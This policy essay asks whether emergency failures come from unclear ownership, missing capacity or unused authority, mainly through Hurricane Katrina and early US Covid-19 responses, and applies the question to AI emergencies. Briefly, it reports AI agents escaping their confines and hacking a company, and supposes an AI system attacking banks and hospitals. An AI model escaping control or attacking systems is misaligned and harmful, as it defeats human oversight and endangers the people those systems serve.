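Much of the recent writing on AI in the United States takes this view. In October 2026 Federal News Network, a news site for federal employees, published *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, a commentary calling for any collective action on AI to include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting immediately. CNAS lists incident response among three key capacities for managing AI risks, alongside awareness of what is happening and the ability to change policy quickly. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in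 the US government?*, published in July 2026, announced a fellowship to put experts into federal offices as fast as possible because of an "urgent shortage" of staff who could respond to AI security problems. Horizon places such people, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but the complaint is common across the political spectrum.

Money alone may not build capacity quickly. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says the government fails to compete with industry for technical staff because of pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make recruits sell their investments. Its proposals include a part-time reserve of technical experts. A reserve would suit emergencies, because a government needs far more specialists during one than in an ordinary month. AEI's *America is improvising its way through AI governance* adds that each delay in building such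 institutions does more harm than the last, because the technology moves on.

Too few staff can also mean that nobody notices an emergency. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Department of Agriculture, said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human checking the work of AI systems. FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* reports that he would let AI agents run unattended only with minimal privileges and on well-protected networks. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event still wanted humans in the loop. A department in Rojas's position could be clearly responsible for failures in its own systems and still learn about one late.

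A cynical but plausible explanation for why governments reorganise so often is that reorganising is visible and cheap. At a panel in December 2026, Moira Bergin, who works for the Democrats on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, blamed "deferred investment in security" for a run of recent outages that had hit banks and Microsoft services and, in one case, halted air traffic across the country. "It is hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses," she said, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. Her party wanted to reverse the cuts, so she was not a neutral witness. But the halt to air traffic is a useful example, because the Transportation Secretary put it down to a badly configured router and there was little doubt about whose job air traffic was. A president can announce a new agency head in an afternoon and get press coverage for it, which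 configuring a router correctly would not bring.

Capacity can also determine which agency takes charge. An analysis in Lawfare warns that if civilian agencies cannot respond to threats from AI, intelligence agencies or the military may become the easy fallback, and heavy-handed restrictions the only tool left. It describes these bodies as expert in their own fields but inclined towards secrecy and central control. If that is right, a law that names a civilian lead without giving it staff will not reliably put that agency in charge.

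It is harder to make leaders willing to act than to hire staff. The journalists Sanger and Volz wrote in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (September 2026) that Washington could barely agree on whether there was much to worry about, even after AI agents had escaped their confines and hacked another company. Asked whether AI might lead to human extinction, President Trump said he had no concerns about it and was worried about losing the race to China. The president has more authority than any lead agency could. If he does not think an event is an emergency, a better-staffed agency can warn him better but cannot make the decision for him.

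Whether a named owner or more capacity would improve a response more depends on which step is weakest, and that varies by country and kind of emergency. As a rough illustration, suppose a response works only if somebody notices the emergency, somebody takes charge and the people on the ground can do the job, with chances of 90%, 90% and 30%. The whole response then works about 24% of the time. Making it certain that somebody takes charge raises this to 27%, while doubling the chance that the people on the ground can do the job raises it to 49%. If taking charge were the step with the 30% chance, a named owner would help more.

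The capacity view also has weaknesses. Almost any failed response could have used more people, so its supporters can blame every failure on a lack of capacity. A fairer test is whether staff and equipment stood idle waiting for an order, because then more of them would not have helped. The view also treats capacity and ownership as alternatives, although naming an owner may be what gets a team funded.

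### Three questions that divide the views

If past responses failed because no agency owned the emergency, the records should show people and supplies ready while officials argued about who could send them. If they failed for lack of capacity, the records should show orders that nobody could carry out, or a leader who had the power and the facts and still waited. Supporters of overlap would expect to find a responsible body that misread the event while others who understood it had no authority to step in. Hurricane Katrina and the first months of Covid-19 are good cases to check because inquiries reconstructed who knew what and when. Several of these patterns may appear in one emergency, and then their order matters, since a shortage on the fifth day cannot explain a delay on the first.

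Reforms made after a failure offer evidence on whether naming an owner improves later responses. If it does, binding decisions should have come faster even where budgets stayed flat. If capacity matters more, responses should have improved where funding rose, however responsibilities were reorganized. Landau's followers would look for emergencies that the new owner missed and that one of the displaced bodies would once have caught, which reformers seldom count.

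Existing assignments of responsibility may cover some AI emergencies. An AI system that breaks into a bank might be like any other hacker, in which case the cyber agency already has the job and needs only enough skilled people. But the same system might attack a bank, a hospital and a laboratory in one morning, or cause a kind of harm that no agency has defined. In those situations, the case is strongest both for a new owner and for several different watchers, provided that the watchers do not all get their information from the company whose system is causing the harm.

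## Hurricane Katrina: no owner, or owners who did not act?

Hurricane Katrina hit the US Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. It devastated an area about the size of the United Kingdom and broke the levees (the banks and walls that keep water out of New Orleans). More than 1,500 people died. The 2006 Senate report *Hurricane Katrina* says that tens of thousands more went without basic supplies for almost a week.

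Katrina is in one respect an easier case than the invented cyber attack. Forecasters saw the hurricane coming, everybody knew what kind of emergency it was, and a federal plan less than a year old made one cabinet member responsible for coordinating the response. If the emergency still had no owner, either the arrangements were faulty or the people in charge did not use them.

### The rules in August 2005

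Under the Stafford Act, the main disaster statute, federal help starts with a request from the state. A governor tells the president that a disaster has overwhelmed the state, the president declares an emergency, and federal agencies can then recover the cost of helping, according to *Military Operations*, a chapter of the Senate investigators' report. After a declaration, the president can direct any federal agency to protect life and property. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put the average at 50 declarations a year, so officials had plenty of practice with ordinary disasters.

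Most requests went through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the new Department of Homeland Security. A request for active-duty soldiers went from a state official to FEMA's coordinating officer, then to a military counterpart, a joint task force, Northern Command (the headquarters for military operations in North America) and two offices in the Pentagon. Staff at each stage checked that the request was legal and that the military could meet it. House investigators, who traced this route in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), thought it unsurprising that state officials did not understand a process they hardly ever used.

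The National Response Plan of December 2004 covered all federal agencies. USDA's *National Response Plan (NRP) Course Summary* (2004), a training document, lists coordinating federal operations among the duties of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Michael Chertoff held that post in 2005.

The planners knew that waiting for requests could fail when a disaster disabled the governments that were supposed to make them. The Department of Homeland Security's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2004) made an exception for such disasters. Once the Secretary invoked it, agencies would send medical teams, search crews and supplies without a request, and if necessary before the president had declared a disaster. They were to assume that nobody would have reliable information about the damage for at least 24 to 48 hours, and to send everything on a prepared list unless somebody could credibly show that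 it wasn't needed.

The annex had two weak points. Only the Secretary or his delegate could invoke it, and the supplies would wait at a federal staging area until state or local commanders asked for them.

Two federal officers could claim to be in charge in the field. The Stafford Act requires the president to appoint a Federal Coordinating Officer, who alone can commit federal disaster money but cannot give orders to other agencies. Under the plan, the Secretary could also appoint a Principal Federal Official to represent him. This second officer could not commit money and, according to the trade publication Domestic Preparedness, had no "directive authority" over other officials either. Neither officer could own the disaster, because neither could direct the whole response. Participants in a national exercise in April 2005, four months before Katrina, had already confused the two roles.

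### The weekend before landfall

Governor Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana declared a state emergency on Friday 26 August. FEMA's headquarters started working around the clock at 6 a.m. the next day, and at 7.30 the National Weather Service told state and local officials that the storm would probably go "smack dab through the metropolitan New Orleans area". Blanco asked for a federal emergency declaration at 11.41 a.m., and President George W. Bush issued one later that day. Her request contained errors and asked for too little, but the declaration met the pull system's legal requirement almost two days before the hurricane arrived, so the lack of a first declaration did not cause the later delays in federal help.

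Local and military officials also acted. New Orleans ordered the first mandatory evacuation in its history, and Louisiana called up more than twice as many National Guard troops as for any earlier hurricane. (The National Guard is a part-time military force that normally answers to the state's governor.) According to *Hurricane Katrina*, a report for Congress (Bowman, Kapp and Belasco, 2005), Northern Command began its alerts before landfall. But the Guard put too many of its vehicles and supplies at Jackson Barracks, its headquarters in the low-lying Ninth Ward, and lost many of them in the flood.

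Chertoff could have invoked the annex that weekend, because it was meant for use "in anticipation of" a catastrophe as well as after one. He did not do so then or later.

### What Washington knew on Monday

The Department of Homeland Security had an operations center that collected reports from other agencies and passed them to the department's leaders and the White House. Senate investigators reconstructed the center's day hour by hour in *Lack of Situational Awareness*. The table lists some of the reports they found. All times are Central.

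| Monday 29 August | Who reported it | What they reported | Did it reach the operations center? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.14 a.m. | Weather Service, New Orleans | A levee breach on the Industrial Canal | Apparently not |
| 9.00 a.m. | The department's own adviser in New Orleans | People trapped in attics, flooding worse every minute | Yes |
| 10.13 a.m. | White House Homeland Security Council | A reported breach, with 6 to 8 feet of water in the Ninth Ward | Apparently not |
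| 12.51 p.m. | Coast Guard | A breach, with 3 to 8 feet of water in the Ninth Ward | Yes |
| 4.00 p.m. | Weather Service, regional headquarters | Two breaches, much of downtown under water | Yes, but its leaders apparently missed it |

In their regular 5 p.m. situation report, the center's staff wrote that, according to preliminary reports, the levees had held. The investigators found one statement that could have supported this. On a video conference late that morning, Blanco had said, "I think we have not breached the levee," and added that this could change. Chertoff and FEMA's director, Michael Brown, were on the call, and both could hear William Lokey, the Federal Coordinating Officer in Louisiana, describe eight to ten feet of water in St. Bernard Parish, next to the city.

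Matthew Broderick, who ran the center, told investigators that the only evidence he had personally seen was pictures of people drinking beer and partying in the streets of New Orleans. His staff drew up plans for tracking events like the Super Bowl, but he conceded that they had none for Katrina. He did not know that the department had an adviser in New Orleans sending him reports.

Between 6.35 and 10.47 p.m. the staff sent three emails that contradicted their own report. The second relayed what Marty Bahamonde, the only FEMA official in the city, had seen from the air: a quarter-mile breach, bodies in the water and perhaps three-quarters of New Orleans flooded. Chertoff did not use email, and the staff did not make sure that he heard the news some other way. He went to bed believing that the levees had held. Brown had said on CNN at 8 p.m. that this was a "catastrophic disaster" and that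 he would have to house tens of thousands of people for months. Almost all the department's witnesses said they did not realize that the city was under water until the next regular report, at 5 a.m. on Tuesday, nearly 21 hours after the Weather Service's first warning.

Those who favour overlapping responsibility would expect a failure like this one, in which several bodies understood the event but the office responsible for it did not. The overlap did not help here because the other bodies all reported to a single office, and leaders trusted that office's summary over anything else. Even the White House, whose own staff had reported a breach at 10.13 a.m., received the mistaken report that evening. Overlapping responsibility is useful only if the additional bodies can report directly to the decision-maker.

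### Nobody in charge, and too many in charge

After landfall, Chertoff named Brown the Principal Federal Official, to lead all federal forces in the region, according to EHS Today's *National Response Plan is Activated*. Chertoff also called together the National Response Plan's group of senior experts from across the government. By then thousands of people were sheltering in the Superdome, the city's football stadium.

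National Guard and New Orleans police officers were both at the stadium and could talk face to face. The Guard's officers later told House investigators that the police had been in command there, but the senior police officer said the Guard had always been in command. Scott Wells, a FEMA deputy, arrived on Wednesday 31 August and found "nobody in charge, and no unified command." Rescuers dropped people on dry ground at a highway interchange called the Cloverleaf, where the crowd grew to 6,000 or 7,000 on Thursday. Two state police officials who were there could not say who commanded the site or which agency had opened its medical station. Thousands of people had gathered at the city's convention center, but officials did not set up a command there until Friday, four days after landfall.

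The stadium's evacuation shows the harm this did. On Tuesday night Phil Parr, a FEMA official, worked with Louisiana Guard officers on a plan to fly everyone out by helicopter in an estimated 30 hours. They were ready to start on Wednesday morning. But Blanco had already told Major General Bennett Landreneau, who commanded the Louisiana Guard, to ask Lieutenant General Russel Honoré for active-duty help. Honoré was about to take command of the federal troops, and nobody told FEMA about the request. Early on Wednesday Landreneau ordered the planners at the stadium to stop because Honoré would be taking over, and another group began planning. Parr estimated that the change delayed the evacuation by 24 hours. He was defending his own plan, but House investigators accepted the figure.

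Relations between the federal agencies were no better. Jeff Smith, Louisiana's coordinating officer, counted "literally three separate Federal commands": Lokey's, Honoré's and that of the Principal Federal Official. FEMA officials told the House committee that Brown had kept to his role, but his successor, Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard, immediately began directing operations from a separate command in New Orleans. The department eventually gave Allen both federal posts, which suggests the split was a design fault and not just a clash of personalities.

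Brown testified that he did not know what had happened to some of his requests to the military. He also called Louisiana "dysfunctional" and said he could not work out who ran the state's emergency center. Smith replied that this was "just plain bull" and that Brown only had to find his own man, Lokey, who was standing next to him.

Some of the confusion was about how FEMA should ask the military for help. On Thursday 1 September FEMA asked the Pentagon to take over the supply of food, water, ice and fuel because it could no longer manage the job. A colonel replied that this would require a call between two cabinet secretaries and a lot of legal advice. FEMA's formal request went out at 6.15 p.m. on Friday, and by 7.41 p.m. the Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, had agreed to it. Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defense, later explained that his department wrote such requests itself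 and sent them to FEMA, whose staff copied them and sent them back.

### The offer Blanco refused

The most famous dispute over ownership concerned the troops. Federal officials first discussed with Blanco whether the president should take control of the Louisiana Guard. The practical drawback was that Guard soldiers can enforce the law under a governor but generally not under federal control. At a meeting on Thursday, Bush agreed with Rumsfeld that the Guard was responding well and decided not to take control of it.

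Bush then offered a compromise. (House investigators date the offer to "Friday, September 1", but that day was a Thursday.) Honoré would receive a commission in the Louisiana National Guard in addition to his federal one. He would command the active-duty troops on behalf of Northern Command and the president, and the Guard on behalf of Blanco. All the troops would have a single commander, but if the governor and the president disagreed, he would have to resolve the conflict himself.

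Blanco declined in writing on Saturday 3 September. She agreed only that the federal forces should have a single commander of their own. According to the House investigators, she had confidence in Landreneau and saw no need for another layer of command. Other Gulf Coast governors took a similar view, and so did Lieutenant General Steven Blum, who headed the National Guard Bureau. Blum thought a state commission for Honoré would not necessarily have added anything, because Honoré did not know the state's people or procedures. Suspicion of federal motives was also widespread. When the head of Northern Command later proposed giving active-duty forces complete authority in catastrophes, the commander of Washington State's Guard called it a policy of "domestic regime change".

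As a result, Honoré led the federal troops and Landreneau led the Guard. The House committee published Northern Command's daily count of both forces across the disaster area, including Mississippi.

| Date | National Guard | Active duty |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | 7,522 | not given |
| 30 August | 8,573 | 1,000 |
| 31 August | 11,003 | 2,000 |
| 1 September | 13,113 | 3,000 |
| 2 September | 16,928 | 4,011 |
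| 3 September | 22,624 | 4,631 |
| 4 September | 30,188 | 10,952 |
| 5 September | 32,760 | 15,204 |
| 9 September | 50,116 | 21,408 |

These counts are rough. The National Guard Bureau counted 9,668 soldiers from the Army Guard alone in the area on 30 August, more than Northern Command recorded for the whole Guard. Blum testified that more than 9,700 Guard troops were in New Orleans by that date, but state commanders reported 5,149 in Louisiana that day, out of 9,794 across four states.

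The House committee gave two answers on whether Blanco's refusal delayed federal soldiers. Its chapter on command said that it had, but its chapter on the military said only that the dispute "may have slowed" them. The second version fits the dates better. The first Navy and Air Force personnel reached Louisiana late on Thursday and the first Army units early on Friday, before she refused, and the number of active-duty troops more than doubled the day after she did. At most, the dispute may have slowed the build-up while it was unresolved.

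The two commands did get in each other's way once the troops arrived. Soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division moved into a sector that the Guard was already patrolling. Helicopters from the two forces flew rescues over the city on different radio frequencies, with little or no air traffic control, and they sometimes duplicated missions. A Guard division that arrived on 6 September waited almost a week for the equipment it needed to sort out its radio frequencies.

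Mississippi's experience complicates the argument that the two chains of command were to blame. It also had Guard and active-duty troops under separate commanders. Its governor relied on the Guard and did not request active-duty help, but federal units still came. Honoré called or visited the state's Guard commander, Major General Harold Cross, every day and did nothing there without his consent. A Marine general took on tasks for Cross without worrying about whose authority applied. Cross said the federal units "always took a subordinate, support role." The same divided law caused much less trouble in Mississippi, where everybody accepted who was leading. However, Mississippi did not have a large flooded city to evacuate, and its emergency managers had more training in working under a shared command.

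### Rescues without orders

The Coast Guard is the best evidence that useful work can happen without an overall commander. One of its helicopters made a first rescue at about 3 p.m. on Monday, in 60-knot winds, and crews were lifting people out of New Orleans two hours later. The service normally kept 15 helicopters in its Gulf district, but within hours of the storm it had sent in 76 aircraft, 131 small boats and more than 4,000 people. By 20 September it had organised the rescue or evacuation of 33,544 people.

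Coast Guard crews did not need specific orders in the first days, because there were people on roofs wherever they flew. For three days there was no air traffic control, and pilots kept out of each other's way by radio. This independence depended on years of central planning. The Coast Guard trains all its pilots to the same procedures, so two who have never met can fly together. The crews also belonged to one service, and an air station coordinated their aircraft, so the rescue was not leaderless, although no one outside the Coast Guard directed it.

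The failures came after the rescues. Crews put people down on the nearest dry ground and, with so many still in the water, did not record names or locations. The House committee found that some survivors were then stranded for long periods without food, water or shelter. Wells complained that senior Coast Guard officers refused to meet FEMA and the state to plan searches together. Captain Bruce Jones, who ran the Coast Guard's air operations, thought that he and the National Guard had coordinated well enough and that two commands were a sensible way to divide the work. Both may be right, because a single crew can lift a family from a roof, but it takes several agencies to look after that family for the next three days.

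States also sent each other help without a federal commander. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, a state can ask other states for Guard units, and they are free to refuse. Louisiana made 451 requests and received 29,502 Guard troops. Mississippi received 11,839 from 36 states. Alabama's first 483 soldiers reached Mississippi the day after landfall, partly because the two state commanders knew each other. In most cases the states did the paperwork later. At 7.21 on Wednesday morning Blum called Landreneau, who had not slept for two days and wanted 5,000 soldiers. Another general on the line told Landreneau they were "going to push help". By noon Blum was on a conference call with the commanders of every state's Guard.

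This fits Ostrom's view that bodies with no common superior can still work together. But once there were too many requests for pairs of states to handle between themselves, Blum's bureau had taken on the job of matching troops to needs. It was indispensable even though it commanded nobody. Improvising also left soldiers working under 54 different payroll systems until 7 September, when the Pentagon put them all on the same federal terms, backdated to 29 August.

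### Three reports, three diagnoses

The House committee published first, on 15 February 2006. Its 520-page report, which WUTC's *White House Report* (2006) described as scathing, listed hundreds of mistakes. The committee concluded that parts of federal, state and local government had "lacked command, lacked control, and certainly lacked unity". It blamed the size of the storm and shortages of staff and money, but put more weight on a failure to act, as the report's title, *A Failure of Initiative*, shows. Fessler (2006) reported that the committee thought Chertoff had reacted late and that earlier involvement by the president might have improved the response. However, the committee did not want a federal commander for every catastrophe, because it thought local control was too important to give up just to make military operations more efficient.

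The White House followed eight days later with *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006). Frances Townsend, the president's own homeland security adviser, led the review, which blamed the system and generally avoided blaming individuals. A passage reprinted in *Katrina's lessons* lists critical flaws in four areas: unified management of the national response, command within the federal government, officials' knowledge of the plans, and regional planning. According to The Washington Times (2006), the 125 recommendations included letting the federal government take over the whole operation from states and cities in "extraordinary circumstances". David Heyman, a security analyst, said in the Los Angeles Times' *White House Reports Lessons From Katrina* that it was unclear when the military would be in charge and when Homeland Security would be. Even a better-chosen lead agency would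 still need a rule for when it takes charge.

The longest inquiry was by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Its report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), drew on 22 hearings, more than 400 witnesses and 838,000 pages of documents. The first of the four broad causes it gave, according to American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee*, was that officials at every level had neglected to prepare for a catastrophe they had been warned about. The senators described Bush and the White House as appearing indifferent until two days after the storm, and thought the Department of Homeland Security had either misunderstood the federal plans or refused to follow them, according to an Associated Press story in the Jackson Free Press.

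The three inquiries agreed on most of the facts. They differed over whether the system or the people had failed, and the investigators in each had an interest in the answer. The president's staff, who conducted one, naturally preferred flaws that no particular person had caused. Congress, which conducted the other two, had helped to decide FEMA's budget. Joseph Lieberman, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, acknowledged this when he spoke of "a FEMA disaster waiting to happen" because "we" had not given it the money to get ready.

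The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, came closest to describing an ownership gap. In preliminary findings quoted by PBS (2006), it said that key officials had misunderstood their roles under the plan, that the federal government had generally waited for states to ask for help, and that this resulted in multiple chains of command. It praised the Coast Guard and the Department of Defense for acting before the storm arrived.

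### Sorting the delays

| Delay | How long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security leaders learn that the levees have failed | Nearly 21 hours | Information and authority that officials did not use |
| Chertoff invokes the Catastrophic Incident Annex | Never | Unused authority |
| Evacuation of the Superdome | About 24 hours, on Parr's estimate | Unclear ownership |
| Officials set up a command at the convention center | Four days | Unclear ownership, and poor information |
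| The Pentagon takes over supplies | About a day before FEMA's formal request | Missing capacity at FEMA, then unclear procedure |
| Louisiana's emergency center resumes conference calls with the parishes | 11 days | Missing capacity |

Unused authority best explains the initial failure. On Monday the federal government had a named coordinator with a legal power written for this kind of event. The rule that the owner must recognise the event only partly excuses Chertoff. He did not know that the levees had failed, but the annex did not require certainty, and he had known for two days that a powerful hurricane was heading for a city with large parts below sea level. By Tuesday morning his department also knew about the flood. Bush, the residual owner, had even more power, because he could direct every federal agency from Saturday onwards.

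The evidence for unclear ownership is strongest from Wednesday onward, especially where survivors were waiting. The Superdome meets the test for an ownership gap almost perfectly, because people and a finished plan were ready but work stopped over who would carry out the plan. Food shipments failed in a similar way. The Pentagon's supply agency refused to load ration packs onto trucks FEMA had provided, because the trucks did not belong to an approved carrier, and said it would arrange its own transport within 24 to 48 hours. The internal email about this, which ended "SEND MRE'S NOW," was sent on 4 September.

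Responders were short of staff, training and equipment throughout the week. Louisiana's emergency center had about 40 trained full-time staff, or 20 for each 12-hour shift, and some 200 people crowded into a room built for 50. FEMA's response teams had never trained together because funding for it had ended in 2003. FEMA tried to send its mobile command center into New Orleans, but the trailer was too big to get through. The Congressional Research Service's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) found some evidence that overseas deployments had left National Guard units short of equipment, although both the Guard and the Pentagon denied that the deployments had harmed the response.

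Some of what looked like an ownership gap was a lack of capacity. The police, the Guard and the city government in New Orleans all lost their headquarters to the flood, and it is hard to agree on who is in command without working telephones. The House committee wrote that "overwhelmed organizations cannot achieve unity of command." But a lack of capacity does not explain the argument at the Superdome, where the officers involved were in the same building, or the failure to use an annex that needed only the Secretary's decision.

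It is hard to say how much that decision would have changed. House investigators thought that the annex, as written, would have delayed the active-duty troops even if Chertoff had used it, because it still relied on state and local commanders to absorb the federal help. Invoking it on Saturday would probably have put more medical teams and water within reach of New Orleans by Monday night. Someone in the city would then have had to ask for them, and on Wednesday the two forces at the Superdome each thought that asking was the other's job.

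## The first months of Covid-19 in the United States and the United Kingdom

Covid-19 spread for weeks before most officials treated it as an emergency, and it then affected every state and every ministry at about the same time. Katrina, by contrast, had struck one region in one night, and the kind of emergency was obvious. The United States and the United Kingdom had both chosen their health departments in advance as the lead agency for a pandemic. Both governments took the lead away from those departments within days of each other, at the end of February and the start of March 2020.

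### The exercise of August 2019

In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed a pandemic in which it would lead the federal response instead of FEMA. The 2009 influenza pandemic and later outbreaks of Ebola and Zika had convinced HHS that the country needed this practice. The rehearsal, called Crimson Contagion, began with two discussion exercises and a seminar and ended with a four-day exercise on 13–16 August. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and coalitions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations.

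In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of bird flu that passes easily between people, and they carry it home by air. The first American case appears in Chicago. The players took over 47 days later, when forecasters expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The health secretary had already declared a public health emergency and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic, so the players never had to decide whether the event was an emergency. They practiced only the response, and they disagreed about who was in charge of it.

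Two federal plans, from 2017 and 2018, made the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) the lead agency for a pandemic. A 2016 presidential directive allowed a department other than Homeland Security to lead in unusual emergencies, but gave it no means of assigning work to other departments or paying them for it. A 2003 directive gave the coordinating role to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Some officials thought these documents made HHS the only lead, while others thought HHS led on health and Homeland Security's FEMA dealt with the wider consequences.

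The participants adopted the second reading but then did not know whom to report to. HHS and FEMA each sent the White House their own briefings for senior leaders, and participants could not tell which were official. FEMA asked HHS what to tell other departments to do, and often got no answer before the exercise ended. State officials were unsure whether the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or HHS's preparedness office was in charge, although both are part of HHS.

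Money raised the same problem, because FEMA can pay other agencies from its Disaster Relief Fund only after the president has made a declaration under the Stafford Act. The act's definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics, and presidents had made declarations for a disease only in 2000, for West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey. Without a declaration, HHS would have to ask Congress for money, which could take more than two months. HHS estimated that it would need over $10 billion immediately, and warned that other countries would buy the available masks and drugs in the meantime.

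HHS wrote this report, and its main recommendations would have given HHS more power and money. It also recorded some success. Leaders of the two agencies met on the first day to sketch a joint structure, and daily after that. This was the start of a unified command, in which organizations keep their own authority but agree on one plan. Robert Kadlec, who ran the preparedness office, signed a covering message on 9 December 2019 that asked for solutions officials could write into policies and plans. The CDC confirmed the first American case of Covid-19 six weeks later.

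### One test and three offices

The exercise had skipped the first 47 days of its pandemic. In the real one, the worst American mistake happened in that period.

Three offices each controlled part of the testing system. The CDC designed the first test and supplied it to state laboratories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which tests anyone could use. The health secretary, Alex Azar, supervised both agencies. On 31 January he declared a public health emergency, which made it harder to offer a test. Hospital and university laboratories often use tests they have developed themselves, but the FDA's position was that they needed its authorization to do so during a declared emergency.

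The FDA authorized the CDC's test on 4 February. State laboratories checked the first kits and many got unreliable results, and on 12 February the CDC acknowledged the fault. It later traced the trouble to contamination of one component and a flaw in the design of another. On 26 February state laboratories got permission to leave out the suspect component. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories use their own tests while it was still reviewing them, 17 days after the CDC had admitted that its kits didn't work. (South Korea, which had reformed its rules on emergency tests after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, had approved a private company's kit on 4 February.)

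The CDC was trying to make its kit work, and the FDA was trying to keep bad tests out of use. Ensuring that the country could test enough people was the responsibility of the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), who oversaw both agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025) later concluded that HHS had struggled to lead the testing effort because it required close coordination with public and private bodies. The 19 experts GAO consulted made nearly 100 suggestions, including a national testing strategy with clear roles and a group to coordinate everyone involved.

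Azar had accepted the job and had authority over both agencies, so the delay was not strictly an ownership gap. It was closer to the Monday of Katrina, when a cabinet secretary had the power to act and did not use it. A shortage of capacity does not fully explain the delay either, because some laboratories had staff, machines and tests of their own and were waiting for permission.

Landau's argument for duplication fits this case best. The United States depended on a single test from a single maker, and a rule kept backup tests out of use. But the rule had a purpose, because a backup test is only useful if someone checks that it works. In March the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which detect past infection, without reviewing them first. It had to tighten that policy in May after inaccurate tests reached the market.

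### From HHS to FEMA

The White House set up a coronavirus task force on 29 January, chaired by Azar. At a press conference on 26 February, President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response and said that the number of American cases, then 15 by his count, would soon be close to zero. The next day Pence said that he was leading the task force and that Azar still chaired it.

The change moved the lead from a department to the centre of government, as advocates of a central lead would want. But a vice president has no department, and his influence depends on the president's backing. Responsibility fell to Trump by default, as it had to Bush during Katrina, and Trump did not yet seem to consider the outbreak a serious emergency.

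On 13 March Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, which opened FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund. After their exercise, HHS officials had thought this unlikely and expected the president to decide state by state, as governors asked. Trump relied on a provision that requires no request when the federal government has primary responsibility for an emergency. By 11 April he had also declared a major disaster in all 50 states, which no president had done before for one event. The exercise participants' legal doubts were real, but the president could get around them with one decision, and nobody had settled the question in the six weeks after Azar's own declaration.

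FEMA took over leadership of federal operations from HHS on 19 March, 58 days after the first confirmed case. HHS had wanted the powers of a lead agency, but the White House gave the job to FEMA, which already had them, along with a national coordination centre and offices in every region. The choice fits what Diekmann's students expected, which was that the player who could act most easily would act. But the plans had given FEMA a supporting role, and it had no expertise in epidemics. During the exercise it had relied on HHS for guidance and often failed to get it. The change also came mid-response, when hospitals in New York were already filling up.

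### Many buyers for the same supplies

A disaster relief system that relies on states to request federal help works badly when every state asks for the same thing in the same week. On 16 March Trump told governors to try to get ventilators and other equipment for themselves. When they did, they competed with each other, with foreign governments and with FEMA. Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, compared it to bidding on eBay.

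The exercise had shown signs of some of these problems. States had struggled to request supplies, and most did not understand how the federal government would distribute the Strategic National Stockpile, its reserve of medical goods. Federal officials had been unsure how they could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government speed up supplies from private industry.

GAO later surveyed the states and other jurisdictions that draw on the stockpile. According to Government Executive (2024), 24% did not know whom to contact for supplies during Covid-19. The process for requesting supplies differed from the written guidance for 35%, and the process for receiving them differed for 42%. In the later mpox outbreak, these figures fell to 30% for requesting and 27% for receiving, so the receiving process improved more.

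A single federal buyer would not have increased the supply of masks. HHS had warned in its exercise report that factories around the world could not meet demand in a severe pandemic, so the shortage was mostly one of capacity. Putting one agency in charge matters for how a government distributes the available supply. Suppose that manufacturers have 10,000 ventilators to sell and the states want 30,000. One buyer must still refuse two-thirds of the requests, but it can give priority to the states with the greatest need. Fifty buyers bid up the price, and the ventilators go to whoever pays most or calls first. The best argument for many buyers is that they may find suppliers a single office would overlook, but it applies only while such suppliers remain.

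Moving the lead to FEMA did not settle who was responsible for supplies. In September 2020, GAO recommended that HHS work with FEMA on plans to reduce shortages for the rest of the pandemic. GAO found that HHS had still not done so in January 2022 and that this had contributed to that month's shortages, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS falling short in handling public health crises, GAO says*.

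### What the auditors have asked for since

That January GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its High-Risk List. The designation carries no immediate penalty but is meant to alert Congress that an agency needs close attention (Associated Press, 2022). GAO said HHS had trouble establishing clear roles and failed to understand what key partners could do. HHS had left 72 of GAO's recommendations since 2007 unaddressed, according to KTVZ's *HHS is at 'high-risk' of failing to respond*. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* traced the problems back more than a decade, through the 2009 influenza pandemic, Zika, Ebola and several hurricanes.

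After the exercise, HHS reported that it had no mechanism for directing anybody, but it had not used the powers it did have. By law the health secretary can make agreements with other agencies that give HHS operational control of their emergency medical staff and equipment, though not of the armed forces. HHS officials told the auditors that they had never used this power, and GAO's *Exploring HHS Interagency Agreements* also records that they had not used their statutory power to coordinate other departments. They thought the existing national guidance was sufficient. HHS's claim could still be partly true, because an agreement needs the other agency's consent, so HHS could not use one to force a reluctant agency to help. But HHS could have signed such agreements when there was no emergency, which would have settled some of the questions that the exercise's players raised in August 2019.

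Progress since then has been slow. In May 2025 HHS had 35 open priority recommendations from GAO, covering seven areas that included leadership of health emergencies (GAO 2025). HHS had carried out four in the previous year, and GAO had added four. In 2026 GAO recommended that the preparedness office and the CDC, whose roles the states could not tell apart in the exercise, find a way to coordinate their two programs that help health departments and hospitals prepare. HHS agreed, and GAO listed the recommendation as open, with a formal reply due that summer.

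### The British health department takes the lead

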